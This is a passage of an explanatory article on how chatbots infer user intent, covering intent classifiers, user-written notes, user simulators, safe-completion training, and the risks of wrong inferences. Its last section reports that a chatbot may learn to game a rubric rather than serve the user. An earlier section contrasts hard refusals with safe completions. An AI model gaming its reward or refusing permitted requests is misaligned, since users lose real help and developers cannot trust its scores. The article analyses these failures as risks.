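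Ferrao and colleagues also found cases in which a model described the intent correctly but still chose the wrong label. Of 71 harmless requests that the basic fine-tuned model labeled harmful and the final model did not, there were at least six for which both models wrote nearly the same intent. The final model had learned to base its label on the intent rather than on an alarming word.

A written description of intent is harder to check than a label. The judge that compared the models' descriptions with the annotators' agreed only moderately with an expert (kappa = 0.48), while two people agreed with each other at 0.60. The annotators had also inferred the intents from the prompts alone, so the classifier learned to match their interpretation, which the people who wrote the prompts might have disputed.

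### Training on what users say they wanted

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to do everyday tasks of their own choice with one of 20 chatbots, and to write private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The 10,174 notes often contain things that the messages leave out. In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip, and the user's note shows that they are inexperienced with international travel and anxious about it.

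Three leading models of early 2026 tried to infer these notes from the conversations. Their versions averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for people's reactions on a 1-to-5 scale of similarity in meaning, where 3 means partial overlap. A developer who has a model write intent descriptions for training data should therefore expect many of them to miss the user's actual intent.

Jin and colleagues also used the notes for training. They found replies that users had disliked, had a model rewrite them, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the rewrites. The table shows how often its replies then won on Arena-Hard, a test of following instructions:

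| Source of the corrections | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.6% |
| Follow-up messages in WildChat | 41.8% |
| Follow-up messages in the new dataset | 44.0% |
| Private notes in the new dataset | 47.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary follow-up messages, which developers already have. The notes yielded about 1,000 disappointing replies and the messages 450, so the notes' advantage may come from the larger number of corrections as well as from what people wrote. The experiment used only people's reactions, not their reasons for asking, which are closer to intent. It also tested general instruction following, so it doesn't show that the people who wrote the notes would have been happier with the new replies.

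A model can also learn from follow-up messages to anticipate what users expect before they complain. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 34,876 unmet expectations from follow-ups in WildChat, then scored models' first replies against them. GPT-4o did best of six older models but averaged only 2.72 out of 5. The test is hard by design because it includes only expectations that an earlier reply had failed to meet.

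Li and colleagues then trained a small module to infer users' expectations and pass them to an unchanged chatbot as a set of numbers. This consistently improved how well the chatbot's replies met those expectations. The numbers may keep details that a label would lose, but neither the developer nor the user can read them to check what the module inferred.

### Giving simulated users an intent

Developers can also use real conversations to build simulated users with hidden goals, like those that helped train CollabLLM. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built such a simulator from 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, and the simulator learned to produce the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far. The summaries gave the general aim without the details, because simulators that received a full description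 just repeated it, and developers couldn't steer simulators towards a task without any description.

When the simulator received the summary of a user's intent, its perplexity on real users' messages from another dataset fell from 14.9 to 7.4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The simulator was also far better than GPT-4o at recognising when a person would end the conversation.

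A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6 on 65 coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4 when the trained simulator did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulator behaving more like a real user, rewording things and revealing details gradually. But the simulator often added demands, such as a name for the function, which may have caused some of the assistant's failures.

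*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) measured how useful simulators are for training. Copies of a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B, were trained with different simulators. In each conversation, the simulator and the judges were given the intent, but the chatbot received only the messages. If the intents behind a given request appear in their real proportions, this setup trains the chatbot on the average over P(i|q) without anyone calculating the probabilities.

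The researchers then tested the chatbots on held-out conversations from WildChat, with a checklist of requirements for each:

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.1% |
| A model told to act as a user | 53.6% |
| The same, starting from a real user's first message | 56.6% |
| A model told to act as a user with a given personality | 57.7% |
| A model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% |

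The researchers also asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post, with two of the chatbots side by side. People preferred the chatbot trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original in 58% of comparisons. The chatbot trained with the simplest role-playing simulator won only 51%, which could be chance. The gains on the checklists were largest for creative writing, role play and editing, where a good reply depends most on what the person wants. There was no significant difference for maths or coding.

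A developer who tested only with the simulator used in training could easily have missed this. The chatbot trained with the simplest role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The chatbot trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one.

The inferred intents are a weak point of Suh and colleagues' method. A language model wrote them after reading each whole conversation, and the users never confirmed them. The judges are unlikely to reward a chatbot for noticing a need that the inferred intent left out.

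Simulators may also fail to follow the intent they receive. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulators are extremely poor at this when they have only been fine-tuned on conversations, and adds reinforcement learning that rewards both staying on task and sounding natural. Naous and colleagues had reported that their simulator kept to its intent about 95% of the time, but their test only checked whether it refused an offer to change the subject, so it could pass and still leave out half of what the user needed.

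*Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) gives the simulator a label for each message, such as opening a new task, supplying information or telling the chatbot that its answer was wrong. This would let a developer simulate situations that are rare in the logs. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator also rates each reply from the user's point of view. Chatbots trained on these ratings did better than those trained on an outside judge's scores, and the training took much less computing. However, a simulator that models the user wrongly could both generate the wrong requests and reward the chatbot for fulfilling them.

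### Judging the reply instead of the motive

Developers can make a chatbot's response to risky requests depend less on guessing the user's intent. Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests judge whether a request is innocent, then answer or refuse it. OpenAI's alternative, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), bases the training reward on the reply. The penalty grows with the severity of any harm the reply could do, and the chatbot earns a reward for helping directly or suggesting a safe alternative.

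Someone who asks how to open a lock without the key may be locked out or planning a burglary. A chatbot can reply without deciding which is true. For example, it can explain how locksmiths check who lives at an address, which helps a person who is locked out but is of little use to a burglar.

OpenAI found that this training made replies substantially more helpful, and safer when a request could serve good or bad ends. The paper's controlled experiments are more convincing than its comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work, but its own method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

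These results are consistent with the finding that safety classifiers benefit from modelling intent, because a classifier that screens requests has to decide before a reply exists. Safe-completion training leaves most of the intent problem unsolved, because most requests are harmless under every reading and the chatbot still has to work out which reply would help.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives guidance on inferring intent without listing intents. According to the constitution, Claude should consider what the person wants right now, the deeper goal behind the request, and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. Claude should also respect people's right to make their own decisions and care about their wellbeing. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out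 other bugs without necessarily fixing them. Guidance like this can apply to requests that no taxonomy anticipated. But it produces no labels to count, so developers still need a taxonomy to measure which kinds of request the model handles badly.

### What a wrong inference can do

A chatbot could try to solve the Pell Grant problem by guessing which students have low incomes and mentioning the grant only to them. If it recognised 70% of low-income students, the other 30% wouldn't hear about the grant, and they would probably be the ones whose messages looked least like those of other low-income applicants. Some richer students would also realise that the chatbot had taken them for poor. Mentioning the grant in every reply about paying for college would avoid both problems and add only a sentence. A developer can check for this kind of stereotyping by changing details that shouldn't matter,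 such as the user's name or dialect, and seeing whether the inferred intent changes.

Users can lose control if they can't see what the chatbot has inferred. Someone whose profile records them as a beginner may keep getting simplified answers and never learn why. An intent written in words is easier to correct than one stored as numbers, but only if the chatbot shows it to the user. The user's statements should also take priority over the chatbot's inferences. A model can learn this from training conversations in which the user rejects the chatbot's interpretation and the chatbot adjusts its response.

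A chatbot may also learn to satisfy the rubric for a type of request instead of the person making it. If the rubric for advice rewards questions about the user's circumstances, the chatbot may ask about income and plans that the user has already described. Amirizaniani and colleagues penalize generic answers, which carries a similar risk because some people who ask whether to quit their job want a plain list of pros and cons. Developers can't detect this problem from a rising rubric score, so they should also track how often users correct the chatbot. If the score improves but corrections don't become less common, the chatbot is probably learning the rubric rather than what its users want.
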